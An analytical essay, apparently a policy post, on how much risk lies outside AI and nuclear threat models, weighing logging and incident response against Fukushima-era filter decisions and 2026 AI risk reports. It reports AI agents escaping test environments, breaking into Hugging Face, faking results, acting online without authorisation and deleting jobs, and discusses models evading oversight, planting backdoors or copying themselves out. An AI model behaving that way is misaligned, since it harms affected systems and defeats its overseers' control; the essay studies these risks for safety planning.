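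A collection of famous failures overstates how much risk lies outside the models, because people rarely investigate at length a scenario that a threat model described correctly and a safeguard then prevented. Three Mile Island and the Shuttle are well-known tests of risk models because the models did badly, or at least because something went wrong. A fair estimate would also include the many systems whose modelled risks turned out to be about right, but few people have collected those cases.

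A count of omissions also doesn't show how much harm they account for. None of the AI incidents of 2026 described here caused a catastrophe, while the threat models concern very large losses. A developer could overlook twenty ways of causing minor damage and still capture nearly all of its expected loss, or overlook a single route to harm that accounts for more expected loss than everything on its list. The 2026 incidents are good evidence that AI threat models omit real routes to harm, but weak evidence about whether the omitted share of expected loss is above or below B's one sixth.

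Developers can also explain these incidents away in the way Downer describes. OpenAI points out that the main model was a research prototype it never intended to release, and that it had switched off the safeguards used in its products. When it later ran the same kind of test with ChatGPT's usual setup, the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. This is relevant to the risk from ChatGPT, but it doesn't excuse the threat model for the test environment, where OpenAI had planned to run the model without those safeguards.

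### Scoring dated threat models

A better test would fix the threat model first and count incidents afterwards. Developers already publish dated documents, so independent scorers could take each later incident, serious or not, and check whether the most recent document published before it covered that kind of incident. The table applies this test to the cases above, though the classifications are debatable.

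| Event | What the earlier analysis contained | What it lacked | Possible classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Small leaks, stuck valves, human error | Operators turning down working cooling by mistake | Listed, rated too low |
| Challenger and Columbia | Known trouble with seals and foam | Realistic probabilities | Listed, rated too low |
| Hugging Face break-in | Agents reaching the internet | Cooperation among supposedly isolated agents | Partly missing |
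| Anthropic's test breaches | Isolation as a safeguard | Models attacking real systems through an open connection | Missing |
| Contractor traffic | Biological misuse, brief filter outages | A large group of users without filters | Harm listed, safeguard failure missing |

The scorers would need a rule about how specific a threat-model entry must be. An entry such as "cyber incident" would cover almost everything in the lower half of the table, and a developer could get a perfect score by listing only broad categories. The scorers could reasonably require enough detail for an analyst to have estimated the entry's probability and tested a safeguard against it. They should also weight each incident by the harm it caused or could plausibly have caused. Otherwise, forty trivial incidents missing from the threat model would outweigh one disaster that was included.

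There are probably enough recorded incidents to begin scoring. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which developers' AI agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. This tracking would reduce the selection problem, because scorers would no longer depend on which failures happened to become public.

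thezvi suggests a stricter standard for the pathways themselves. If a developer lists eight threats and designs its safeguards around them, success against those eight says little about the unexpected. It would count for much only if they were a "held out test set", meaning cases that the designers had not used in their work. A developer could arrange this by having one group write scenarios and keep them from the group that chooses the safeguards.

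Before anything goes wrong, developers could also estimate how many threats they are missing. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing some, then checking what share of a second catch is marked. Similarly, two teams could list threats independently and compare their lists. If one lists 12, the other lists 10, and 6 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6, or 20. Together the teams have found 16, so about four remain. Teams with similar training will tend to think of the same threats, which makes the estimate too low. The method also doesn't measure how much harm each threat might do.

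None of this would produce a quick answer for catastrophes. After 14,500 reactor-years, analysts could still defend rates that differed by a factor of more than five, and AI developers will not have a comparable record for a long time. For the more ordinary losses in the invented example, a few years of scored incidents might be enough to show whether the missing share is closer to a twentieth or a half. B would not be worth its $8 million if the share were a twentieth, but it clearly would be at a half, as long as it prevents about a fifth of the harm that nobody foresaw.

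## Whether low-scoring measures help in unforeseen failures

Even if a developer knew that half of its risk lay outside its threat model, it could not tell whether to buy measure B, logging with an incident response team, without knowing how much of the omitted loss B would prevent. In the invented example, that loss would be $100 million a year, and B would have to prevent at least 4% of it to be worth its cost. The 20% assumed so far is a guess. Evidence for a better estimate has to come from cases in which something unforeseen went wrong while a measure like B was already in place. There are a few such cases from nuclear power, and some from AI developers in 2026.

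### Containment at Three Mile Island and Fukushima

Engineers sized the containment building at Three Mile Island mainly to hold the steam from a burst pipe. In the 1979 accident, which operators made worse by cutting back the emergency cooling, hydrogen from the damaged fuel burned inside the building. According to the NRC's *Evaluation of Options*, part of a 2012 staff paper, the building's large volume and strength kept the release of radioactive material to insignificant levels. It also gave the operators time to work out what had happened and correct their mistakes, and it would have worked the same way whatever had caused the core to melt.

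So a measure can work well in an accident that nobody modelled properly. The case is weaker evidence about measures with low scores, because any risk model that includes core melts would show containment reducing risk to some extent.

Containment failed at Fukushima in 2011. The reactors that melted had Mark I containments, an early American design with much less room for gas. An older study of one such American plant had estimated the chance of containment failure after core damage at about 75%. Three Mile Island never had a long loss of power, but at Fukushima the tsunami also cut off the electricity that operators needed to cool the cores and to open the vents that relieve pressure. One cause therefore defeated two layers of protection that were supposed to be separate.

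### A filter that cost twelve times its modelled benefit

A core melt fills the containment with steam and hydrogen. Operators can open a vent to keep the pressure from bursting the containment, but the escaping gas carries radioactive material. In a boiling-water reactor, the gas can first bubble through a large pool, which traps much of that material. A filter on the vent would trap most of the rest.

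The filtered vent in the Nuclear Energy Institute's sample results had a modelled benefit of zero. After Fukushima, NRC staff made a fuller estimate for the agency's commissioners, covering 31 American boiling-water reactors with Mark I containments or the similar Mark II. Their paper, *Consideration of Additional Requirements for Containment Venting Systems* (2012), compares a vent strong enough to work after the core has melted with the same vent plus a filter.

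| Per reactor | Severe-accident vent | Severe-accident vent with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $2.0m | $16.1m |
| Benefit at one accident in 50,000 reactor-years (best estimate) | $0.8m | $1.3m |
| Benefit at one accident in 5,000 reactor-years | $7.8m | $13.4m |
| The same, at $4,000 per person-rem instead of $2,000 | $9.4m | $16.5m |

On the best estimate, the filtered vent cost twelve times its modelled benefit. The filter alone added $14.1 million in cost and less than $0.6 million in benefit. The staff also simulated a much worse release, in which the pool and sprays trapped little and the economic damage was $33 billion. Under those assumptions, the benefit of the filtered vent would rise to about $15 million, still slightly less than its cost.

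The filtered vent cut the expected radiation dose to the public by 80% in the model, but it scored low because core melts were so rare there that little harm was left to avert. The filter would pay for itself if core melts happened about once in 4,200 reactor-years. The worldwide record to 2011 gives one in 4,800 if Fukushima counts as one accident and one in 2,900 if its three reactors count separately, so the filter is worth its cost only if they are counted separately. That record mixes reactor types, and the American record is better. Still, much of the case for filters was that the model might have underestimated the risk of a known accident, and only part of it concerned failure modes the model omitted.

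The staff recommended filters anyway. They listed eleven considerations they could not express in dollars, most of which favoured better vents. For instance, the calculation had left out accidents at several reactors on one site, as happened at Fukushima. A filter would also trap radioactive material about equally well in any accident where the release did not bypass the containment, whereas the pool's performance depends heavily on how the accident unfolds. Operators who expected a clean release could also vent earlier, which would let out hydrogen, the gas that exploded at Fukushima, and make it easier to keep cooling the core.

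But a filter helps in fewer accidents than this suggests. In a draft risk evaluation, NRC staff expect small releases only if the containment does not also fail in another way. For example, molten fuel can melt through the containment's steel liner unless someone pumps water onto the floor below the reactor. In an unforeseen accident, the filter would be useful only if the pumping worked too.

The filter also nearly failed the NRC's initial screening, before anyone had estimated its benefit. The NRC usually screens a new requirement mainly by its effect on how often the core would be damaged, which a filter cannot change. In its guidance, the agency acknowledges this gap but expects it to matter little, because so few proposals concern limiting the harm after a core melt. Senior managers decided to send the filter on to a full analysis.

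### Why the commissioners declined

Critics disputed the filter's benefit in both modelled and unmodelled accidents. RBR Consultants wrote in *Comments on the Fukushima Accident* (2013) that an extra filter would add no significant health benefit to what Mark I plants already had, and would not be very useful in more serious accidents. RBR preferred minor changes to existing equipment, which owners could make sooner. The Nuclear Energy Institute proposed that each plant devise its own way to limit releases, using its pool and sprays and adding a filter only if it needed one. Some people the staff consulted thought a filter would actually cost $30 million to $45 million.

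In 1999 the NRC's advisory committee was ready to require smoke barriers even though nobody could calculate their benefit. This time, according to the NRC's *Response to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Letter*, the committee did not think the risk estimates justified further measures against releases.

Kristine Svinicki, one of the commissioners, had argued in March 2012 that an American reactor would never need a filter because too much would have to go wrong first. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *To Filter or Not to Filter, That is the Question* replies that she and her colleagues had already voted to require reliable vents, and that the same chain of failures must happen before anyone uses a vent, filtered or not. This is not quite right about the vents they had required by then, which were meant to relieve pressure before the core melted, whereas a filter matters mostly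 afterwards. The argument is a good reply to anyone who wants a vent that works after a core melt but rejects the filter because core melts don't happen, although that person can still object to the filter's price.

In March 2013 the commissioners ordered the cheaper upgrade, vents that work in a severe accident. They also told the staff to prepare the technical basis for a rule on filtering, as the NRC (2013) explained in a letter to Edward Markey, a member of Congress who had pressed for filters. National Geographic's *U.S. Nuclear Regulators Defer Decision on Vent Filters* reports a 3–2 vote to defer the decision on filters, but *NRC Commissioners Vote Down Their Staff Recommendation*, by the campaign group Beyond Nuclear, reports a 4–1 vote against ordering them at once. By the campaign group's account, only the chairwoman, Allison Macfarlane, wanted an immediate order, and three others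 preferred a rule, which would take longer. One of the three was George Apostolakis, who had earlier welcomed the use of risk models to drop requirements that add little to safety.

The vent the commissioners ordered also failed the cost test, since it cost 2.6 times its modelled benefit. They postponed another measure that cost twelve times its modelled benefit. This looks more like a test of whether costs are grossly disproportionate to benefits than a strict comparison of the two.

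The commissioners never adopted the filtering rule. In August 2015 they voted 3–1, with Jeff Baran dissenting, against even asking for public comment on requiring filters, according to a statement by Markey, by then a senator, copied by Three Mile Island Alert (*Markey*, 2015).

### Filters in other countries

Many other regulators and plant owners decided differently. NRC staff's slides on their proposal cover 44 boiling-water reactors outside the United States. Thirteen had working filters and 25 had committed to install them. Four had no filters and no plans to install any.

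After Three Mile Island, the Swedish government required filtered vents at nuclear plants. The owner of the Barsebäck plant installed one in 1985, and the other Swedish plants followed by the end of the decade. The government wanted above all to prevent lasting contamination of land, so it limited the release in a severe accident to about 0.1% of the core's caesium. This limit assumes that the core has already melted, whereas staff at the American regulator priced the contaminated land and multiplied by the small chance of an accident. Two regulators with identical risk models could therefore reach opposite decisions about the filter.

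Other countries' use of filters is weak evidence that they work in unforeseen accidents, because none of those filters has been tested in one. The core melts since 1985 happened at Chernobyl and Fukushima, whose reactors did not have such filters.

### Portable equipment that skipped the cost test

The NRC handled another response to Fukushima differently. In March 2012 it ordered plants to prepare for natural disasters worse than those they were designed to withstand, partly with portable pumps and generators. According to the Southeast Compact Commission's *NRC to Issue Final Rule for Mitigating Severe Events at U.S. Reactors*, the later rule on such "beyond-design-basis" events requires a plant to be able to cope with losing all its normal and emergency alternating-current power and its usual means of removing heat. The plant's owner does not need to predict what would cause the loss.

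These measures did not have to pass a cost-benefit test because the NRC classed the 2012 orders as adequate protection. Nourbakhsh, in *Dealing with Beyond-Design-Basis Accidents in Nuclear Safety Decisions*, explains that the agency may weigh costs only for safety enhancements beyond that level. It had traditionally limited adequate protection to design-basis accidents, some functions that prevent core damage, and emergency plans and strategies. The staff analysed the filter as an enhancement, so its benefits had to justify its cost.

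When the NRC later turned the orders into a general rule, it compared the rule with a baseline in which plants already obeyed the orders. The agency's *Regulatory Analysis* (2015) for the proposed rule therefore put the added cost to the whole industry at only $7.2 million, mostly for checking that plants complied, and estimated past spending on equipment separately. The analysis correctly describes what the rule would change, but it does not show that portable pumps are worth their price.

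### Logs that revealed break-ins months later

The best example in AI of a broad measure helping with an unforeseen failure is Anthropic keeping its test records. In July 2026, the company searched old records and found the three break-ins that nobody there had noticed.

By then the break-ins were over, and the logs had prevented none of them. Anthropic used them to contact those affected, find the open connection and rethink its threat model, which may prevent later incidents. Searching logs averts more harm when the harm builds up slowly. It is useful against a gap that stays open for eleven months, like the one in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters, but logs do little about an attack that does all its damage in an afternoon unless someone is monitoring them during the attack.

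Even live monitoring may not be enough if staff don't act on the alerts. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert two weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face, but staff let the tests continue. The fraction o of omitted losses that a measure like B prevents is therefore a product of several fractions. If the logs capture 80% of unforeseen trouble, staff recognise half of that in time, and their response halves the damage, B prevents 20% of omitted losses, as in the example. If staff recognise only a tenth in time, B prevents 4%, which is just enough to cover its cost when half of all risk lies outside the model.

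### Safety measures that cause accidents

Fermi 1 was an experimental reactor near Detroit, cooled by liquid sodium. Late in its construction, the builders fitted zirconium plates beneath the core as an extra precaution. If fuel melted, the plates were supposed to help spread it out so that it could not collect and restart the chain reaction. In October 1966 a plate broke loose, and the flowing sodium carried it against the core's coolant inlets. Some of the fuel lost its cooling, and two fuel assemblies partly melted. Nobody was hurt and little radioactive material escaped, but the reactor did not run again until 1970.

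In this accident, o was negative. Even a risk model that included the full benefit of the plates for spreading molten fuel would have left out the harm if it didn't include the possibility of a plate coming loose.

The political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) argues in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that extra layers can reduce safety in three ways. They make a system more complicated, so a failure in one part can bring down others. People may neglect a duty because they assume somebody else is doing it. And people who feel better protected may take more risks. Sagan was writing about proposals, made after the September 2001 attacks, to post more guards at nuclear sites, and he pointed out that a guard can also help a thief.

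For example, suppose each guard at a site has a one in 1,000 chance of being an accomplice. A site with ten guards then has about a 1% chance of employing at least one accomplice, and a site with thirty has about a 3% chance. Suppose also that going from ten guards to thirty lowers the chance of a successful attack from outside from 2% to 1%. If an accomplice always succeeds, the overall risk rises from about 3% to about 4%. An analyst whose model included only outside attackers would report that the new guards had halved the risk.

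Sagan accepts that redundancy can work but concludes that someone has to check whether it does. His third mechanism also points to a risk in one advantage the NRC staff claimed for a filter, that it would make operators more willing to vent. If the filter had a hidden fault, that willingness would lead them to release more radioactive material than they would have without a filter.

### What separates the successes from the failures

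The measures that helped do not depend on a particular cause of failure. They limit consequences, or help people notice trouble and recover from it. But the plates at Fermi 1 were also meant to limit consequences, and Fukushima had both containments and vents. A general measure can help in an unforeseen failure, but whether it does depends on its other properties.

Whether a low-scoring measure helps in an unforeseen failure depends partly on whether it needs the same things as the protection it backs up. The walls at Three Mile Island needed no electricity to hold gas, while the vents at Fukushima lost power along with the cooling. Software can have the same weakness as the vents. The setting that exempted Anthropic's contractors turned off both blocking and record-keeping, although the company could still search the messages later. AI developers would do better to store logs where neither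 a mistake in the filter's settings nor an agent that has taken over a server can affect them.

A measure should also do little damage if it fails. The loose plate could block the coolant because the builders had put it in the coolant's path. A log that only copies data out of a system can do comparatively little damage. A response team that can shut down accounts and services needs more care, because anyone who takes over its tools can shut them down too.

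Finally, somebody has to be able to act in time. The containment at Three Mile Island gave operators hours to correct their mistakes. OpenAI's responders had two weeks but did not recognise what the alert meant. By these standards B is promising, but it is a poor candidate if its staff lack the authority to stop a test. The redundant form D is unlikely to cause a disaster, but it has none of the other properties.

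### Measuring it for AI

An AI developer could estimate o by planting faults, which a reactor owner can seldom do safely. A separate group could open a forbidden connection in a test environment, or exempt some dummy accounts from the filters, without telling the response team. The group would then record how many faults the team found and how quickly. Repeating some of the faults without the team would show how many of them other staff would catch anyway.

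Suppose the team contains 8 of 40 equally harmful faults that would otherwise have done their full harm. The estimate of o is then 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 9% to 36%. This puts B's break-even omitted risk between about $11 million and $44 million, or roughly 10% to 30% of all risk. Forty trials would not settle the question, but they would be much better than a guess.

Real incidents, such as METR's 44 documented cases of misbehaving agents, can supply further evidence. For each case, investigators could record how the problem was first discovered, how much harm was still avoidable at that point, and whether any safeguard had made things worse. If outside researchers or victims discovered most of the cases, that would count against internal logging. If most were discovered through stored logs, but only months later, B would deserve credit mainly for limiting slow harms.

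Planted faults can only test for failures that somebody has thought of. The people planting them can reduce this limitation by working from incidents at other companies that the response team has not studied. The faults also have to be small. A team that regularly contains small surprises within an hour may well contain some larger ones, but the trials provide almost no evidence about a catastrophe that is over before anyone reads the alert.

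## What AI developers and regulators do about risks their models omit

Anthropic's Risk Reports treat harm from threats outside the company's list as a separate part of the argument. The August 2026 edition rates each catastrophic risk in words such as "low" instead of estimating a yearly loss, so readers cannot use it to calculate the modelled benefit of measure B, logging with an incident response team. They can, however, see what the company assumes about threats it has not listed.

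### How the August argument fits together

For misalignment, Anthropic adds up harm through its eight listed pathways, harm through other pathways and harm from engineered misalignment. It divides the harm through the listed pathways among three forms of misalignment, and treats each as a product:

probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of that harm the safeguards fail to prevent

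A safeguard can reduce any of these factors. For example, suppose a form of misalignment has a 2% chance of occurring, would cause $10 billion of harm, and would escape the safeguards 30% of the time. The expected harm is $60 million, and a measure that cut the 30% to 20% would reduce it by $20 million. Anthropic does not put figures on the factors. thezvi accepts the equations as true by definition but does not know how anyone would measure their inputs.

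The table gives the ratings as he reports them.

| Form of misalignment | Probability or expected harm | Would safeguards prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Known to exist | Low expected harm | Likely |
| Unknown, severe, present across many situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe, confined to particular situations | Low expected harm, with less confidence | Likely |

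These factors depend on one another more than the formula suggests. If severe misalignment were present across many situations and nobody knew, the company's tests would already have failed, so thezvi doubts that its other protections would work. Anthropic concedes that many of its claims would fail together if its models could undermine oversight without leaving evidence. If two claims each have a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 0.25% when the errors are independent, but 5% when both are wrong only if a shared premise is false.

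### Is the list long enough?

Anthropic justifies its low rating for harm through pathways other than the eight it analysed by claiming that its threat modelling is sufficient. It points to its careful search and argues that, for each of the eight, either the harm is unlikely or the company would notice and stop it.

The argument has some force because the people who made the list know the company's systems well. Protections against the listed pathways, such as code review and limits on access to model weights, would also block some unlisted ones.

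thezvi considers the list useful and even necessary, but he does not accept that ruling out eight dangers rules out the rest. He sees the same pattern in many of the company's arguments: they show that the clearest form of a danger is unlikely, and conclude that the danger itself is unlikely. For instance, the pathways mostly describe a model that sets out to do damage. In OpenAI's July break-in, he thinks, most of the damage was incidental to what the agents were trying to do.

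The ratings are also hard to reconcile. Anthropic argues that harm through the listed pathways is "very low", but it rates engineered misalignment as "low". thezvi points out that the total must then be at least "low", since a total cannot be smaller than one of its parts. Anthropic also rates harm through unlisted pathways as "low". Taken literally, this means that it expects more harm through unlisted pathways than through the eight it studied.

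In the running example, an omitted loss equal to the modelled $100 million would make B worth three times its cost. The inference is fragile because Anthropic has not strictly defined the bands and may have used "low" loosely. But a developer that believed these ratings would choose safeguards largely for their effect on risks outside its list.

### Why the rating rose

Anthropic raised its misalignment rating to "low" in August, citing increased uncertainty, though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says the main trigger was a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately given the Mythos 5 model internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts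 when it published the rating.

Anthropic clearly allowed for risks its model might omit when it published a rating of "low", although its formal argument supported "very low". This adjustment works like NASA's margin for unknown risks and, like that margin, does not identify which safeguard to add. Anthropic's scaling policy also attaches no consequence to the change in rating. thezvi would have been inclined to say "medium", and without strict definitions it is hard to show that either rating is wrong.

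Anthropic changed another rating after discovering that its filters had not covered contractors. In February, it had called the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It later reclassified February's risk as "low", one band higher. Knowing how wide the bands are would help show how large this correction was.

### What the February report conceded

In its February report, Anthropic claimed less for its list of pathways. It wrote that there were many other routes to catastrophe and that it did not think anyone understood them deeply. It said it was not arguing that its list was sufficient, only that it covered the "vast majority" of the relevant risk.

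That phrase could support either decision about B. If it means 90%, a modelled loss of $100 million implies an omitted loss of about $11 million, and B is not worth its cost. If it means 80%, the omitted loss is $25 million, and B is worth its cost. The decision changes at about 83%. Anthropic could make its claim much more useful by saying whether it thinks the figure is above or below such a threshold.

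By August the company had given unlisted harm a separate term, which makes the gap easier to see, but it had also gone from declining to call the list sufficient to claiming that it was. Between those two positions, in April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for the Mythos Preview model put the risk at very low, though higher than for previous models. Three days later Anthropic amended some paragraphs to clarify that they covered only failures similar to those it had already identified in that model, not all future alignment risks. A reader could have taken the original wording to cover unknown failures as well.

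In the February report, Anthropic also listed thirteen claims that its misalignment argument depended on, with examples of events that would undermine each. These events resemble the conditions a developer might set for reconsidering a shelved safeguard. One is finding that a model can plant a lasting backdoor in the company's code without anyone noticing. Another is a government coming to rely heavily on an AI model for high-stakes decisions.

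These conditions are fairly concrete, and some include numbers, but none covers the discovery of a pathway to harm that the report does not list. A surprising action by a model counts only if it could substantially raise the risk from one of the listed pathways. Anthropic might reconsider after other surprises, but the conditions don't require it to.

Anthropic also applied a cost-benefit test to the company as a whole. In February it concluded that continuing to develop and deploy AI was worth the risk to society. It reasoned that the risks from its priority threat models were low and that staying in business let it do beneficial things, such as showing that safety practices are workable and informing the public about AI. The test could count anything worthwhile the company does as a benefit, but it counted only the risks from a short list of catastrophes. If the omitted risk is large, the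 conclusion could be wrong even if Anthropic assessed every listed risk correctly.

### A route that an outside reviewer found

Anthropic had argued that the risk from automated research and development was very low because its AI model was far from full automation. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out a route that this argument missed. AI systems could take over all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results, while people still chose the direction of research. This would fall short of full automation, but it could speed up AI progress enormously.

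The company already knew about this route. In March 2025 it had added to its scaling policy a separate threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI progress, and it also mentioned rapid acceleration in its February threat model. But the argument about risk didn't address it. So a developer can know about a threat, write it into one document and still leave it out of the reasoning that supports a decision. Checking a risk argument against the company's own earlier documents would be an easy way to catch such gaps.

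METR also criticised the evidence for the part of the argument Anthropic did make. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The lowest probability they could choose for the model replacing an entry-level researcher within three months was "<50%", which covers anything from zero to nearly an even chance. In its original review, METR found that Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

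METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It based this on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. In a separate review of sabotage risk, METR (2026) also agreed with Anthropic's rating, but it would have been less confident without weeks of deployment free of major incidents.

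Months of uneventful use provide little evidence about dangers that are rare or that nobody would recognise. METR's conclusion is therefore easier to accept for automated research, which many people would notice, than it would be for threats in general.

Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review but did not, and it made no redactions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires outside review only if a report both covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request a review, but according to thezvi it had not done so for the August report.

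The policy's questions for reviewers cover whether the information is adequate, how good the reasoning is, where they disagree and what they recommend. None specifically covers missing threats. METR found one anyway, but a reviewer who answered only those questions could check every step of an argument about eight pathways without looking for others.

### When rivals lack the safeguard

A developer can also lower a safeguard's modelled benefit by choosing a different baseline. In its reports, Anthropic assesses both marginal risk, which uses other developers' systems as the baseline, and absolute risk, which is the risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices.

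Measure A, the misuse classifier, averts $30 million a year if the attackers it blocks can't get the same help elsewhere. If two thirds can get it from a rival's unfiltered model, A averts only $10 million, which just covers its cost.

Anthropic's scaling policy defends this sort of reasoning on the grounds that the danger to society depends on what all developers do together. If one paused to add protections while the others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. The argument is persuasive for a filter that attackers can easily avoid, since using it protects nobody.

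But rivals can reason in the same way. Suppose two developers offer equally capable models, and each can buy a filter for $10 million a year. Attackers use whichever model has no filter, so the filters avert $30 million of harm if both developers have one and none otherwise. Buying both is worthwhile, because together they cost $20 million.

If neither developer has a filter, each calculates correctly that buying one alone would achieve nothing, so neither buys. If both already have filters, they keep them, because each calculates correctly that dropping its own would bring back the whole $30 million of harm. The same rule can therefore lead to either outcome, depending on where the developers start. On these figures, a regulator that required both filters would leave everyone better off, but neither company would see that from its own marginal analysis.

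The argument from rivals also applies more to some safeguards than to others. An attacker can switch to another company's model, but when a developer's own agents break out of a test environment, a competitor's carelessness does not mean the harm would have happened anyway. B therefore keeps much of its value when judged by its marginal effect, and a developer that discounted all its safeguards by the same fraction would undervalue it.

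Anthropic's policy puts some limits on this reasoning. The company promises to acknowledge significant absolute risk even if its contribution is small. If it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and goes ahead partly because of what rivals are doing, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and explain how the comparison affected its decision. The report normally needs approval only from the chief executive and one other officer, but the board and the Trust must approve it if the comparison plays a major role.

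OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a similar clause. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

Comparisons with rivals can also lead to more protection. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it. But this promise covers only improvements against the risks Anthropic has prioritised. A rival's excellent incident response team might not count if most of its value was in handling other risks.

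Anthropic does not always act on marginal risk. It limited Mythos 5 to invited users because the model can carry out cyber-attacks, although according to rud.is, equally capable models such as GLM 5.3 are freely available. If so, the restriction has little marginal benefit, but a marginal analysis that wrongly assumed this would have dropped a valuable safeguard.

### Safeguards that Anthropic dropped or narrowed

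The changelog of Anthropic's scaling policy records why the company relaxed some of its requirements. The table lists several of these changes. Anthropic calls its basic set of protections ASL-2 and a stricter set ASL-3.

| Date | Change | Reason given | Type of reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | ASL-2 security no longer has to cover large-scale attacks or distillation (training another model on a model's outputs) | Models at this level are not yet dangerous enough | Small modelled benefit, no figures |
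| October 2024 | Full assessments after six months of improvements to a model instead of three | Frequent tests left too little time for thorough ones | Staff time |
| March 2025 | No commitment to define the next level's tests in advance | Unnecessary complexity | Practicality |
| May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to cover sophisticated insiders | Theft by the few capable employees would not significantly affect risk | Small modelled benefit, no figures |
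| February 2026 | Protections beyond the company's own plans become recommendations for the whole industry | One developer cannot make the industry safe alone | Competition |

None of these decisions was based on a calculated benefit. The one about insiders is closest to the screen in the running example. Anthropic asked what protection against skilled insiders would add under each of its threat models. In the threat model for weapons, many people gain access to an unfiltered model, more likely through a jailbreak than through theft. In the threat model for automated research, the AI sabotages work from inside the company, which doesn't require anyone to steal the model. Anthropic narrowed the requirement because protection against insiders would do little in either case.

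This reasoning is sensible if those are the only threats that matter. But anyone who stole a model could also use it for other purposes, such as cyber-attacks, without the company's filters. The policy has no separate threat model for cyber-attacks, although according to rud.is they affected more of the August report than anything else. The changelog gives no indication that Anthropic counted them. Doing so might not have changed the decision, because guarding against employees whom a foreign state has recruited is difficult and expensive.

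The 2026 change affected security level 4 (SL4), the second-highest of five levels on a RAND scale. SL4 is meant to stop most attacks by the leading state hacking organisations. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for everyone, and includes security "roughly in line with" SL4 only in the recommendations. Anthropic itself promises ambitious research projects on security.

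The stated reason for this change is competition, but feasibility probably matters too. According to rud.is, Anthropic says in the August report that no leading developer can yet withstand the most sophisticated state attackers. Neither reason implies that SL4 would do little good, so the safeguard was not dropped because its modelled benefit was small. Anthropic still thinks the industry would need something like SL4.

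A developer can also weaken a safeguard by changing what triggers it. In May 2026, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons to track the threat more closely. A model now crosses the threshold if it could replace one of the few specialists, perhaps hundreds in the world, whose expertise is needed to develop such weapons. thezvi thinks this is a reasonable main scenario but worries that it excludes other ways a model could help. A model that helped in one of those ways would not cross the threshold that triggers stronger protections.

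Anthropic is also adding broad measures that resemble B. It plans to keep comprehensive logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models. However, it has tied this plan to a single threat, since it aims to finish by the time its models can automate research. The logs would be useful before then. In one incident described by rud.is, an agent deleted many computing jobs, and Anthropic could not confirm why because it had no record of the agent's actions.

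Anthropic also intends to keep data from users of its most capable models for 30 days, including users who now have agreements that it keeps no data. It plans to do this because some harmful projects are visible only across many requests, and it says it has caught several attacks by looking at requests together. Some customers will dislike the change. Anthropic justified the measure by explaining how it works and pointing to cases, without estimating its benefit in money. Advocates of B could make the same kind of argument.

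### The European code

The European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models.

Signatories must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber-attacks and harmful manipulation. They must also search for others through a structured process, develop scenarios and model each risk they identify. The mandatory list makes cyber-attacks harder to omit than they would be in a document whose scope the company sets. Anthropic does not present its Risk Reports as covering everything that regulators require, and says it will deal with any further requirements in separate documents.

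The code also makes some allowance for risks that nobody has listed. Signatories must include open-ended tests, which look for unexpected behaviour instead of a known danger. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin for the limits of their assessment, and they may consider, among other things, how accurate similar assessments have been. A scored record of earlier threat models would help them judge that accuracy.

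The code does not say how large the margin should be. The margin applies to deciding whether a risk is acceptable, not to scoring each safeguard. A company could meet the requirement by strengthening a filter against a listed threat, and would have no particular reason to choose B.

The code comes closer to requiring basic protections for security. It sets out objectives, such as protecting models against insiders, including AI systems that try to sabotage the company or copy themselves out of it. A signatory may replace a listed measure with a cheaper or better one that achieves the same objective, but it cannot drop the objective just because its own risk model shows little benefit.

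### Safety cases before training

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed writing safety cases before training runs. A developer normally supports a safety case with tests, but before training there is no finished model to test. The developer would have to argue from earlier models, planned safeguards and its list of threats. An omission from that list would therefore matter more than in a safety case written just before release.

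But the early date has an advantage. A safety case due at release would have come too late, or not at all, for the research prototype behind the Hugging Face break-in.

Such a requirement might or might not lead a developer to buy B, depending on what the safety case has to cover. A developer that must discuss only the threats it has listed could submit a convincing case without any means of noticing others. If it must also explain who would detect an unexpected failure during training and who has the authority to stop the run, it would need something like B before it could start.
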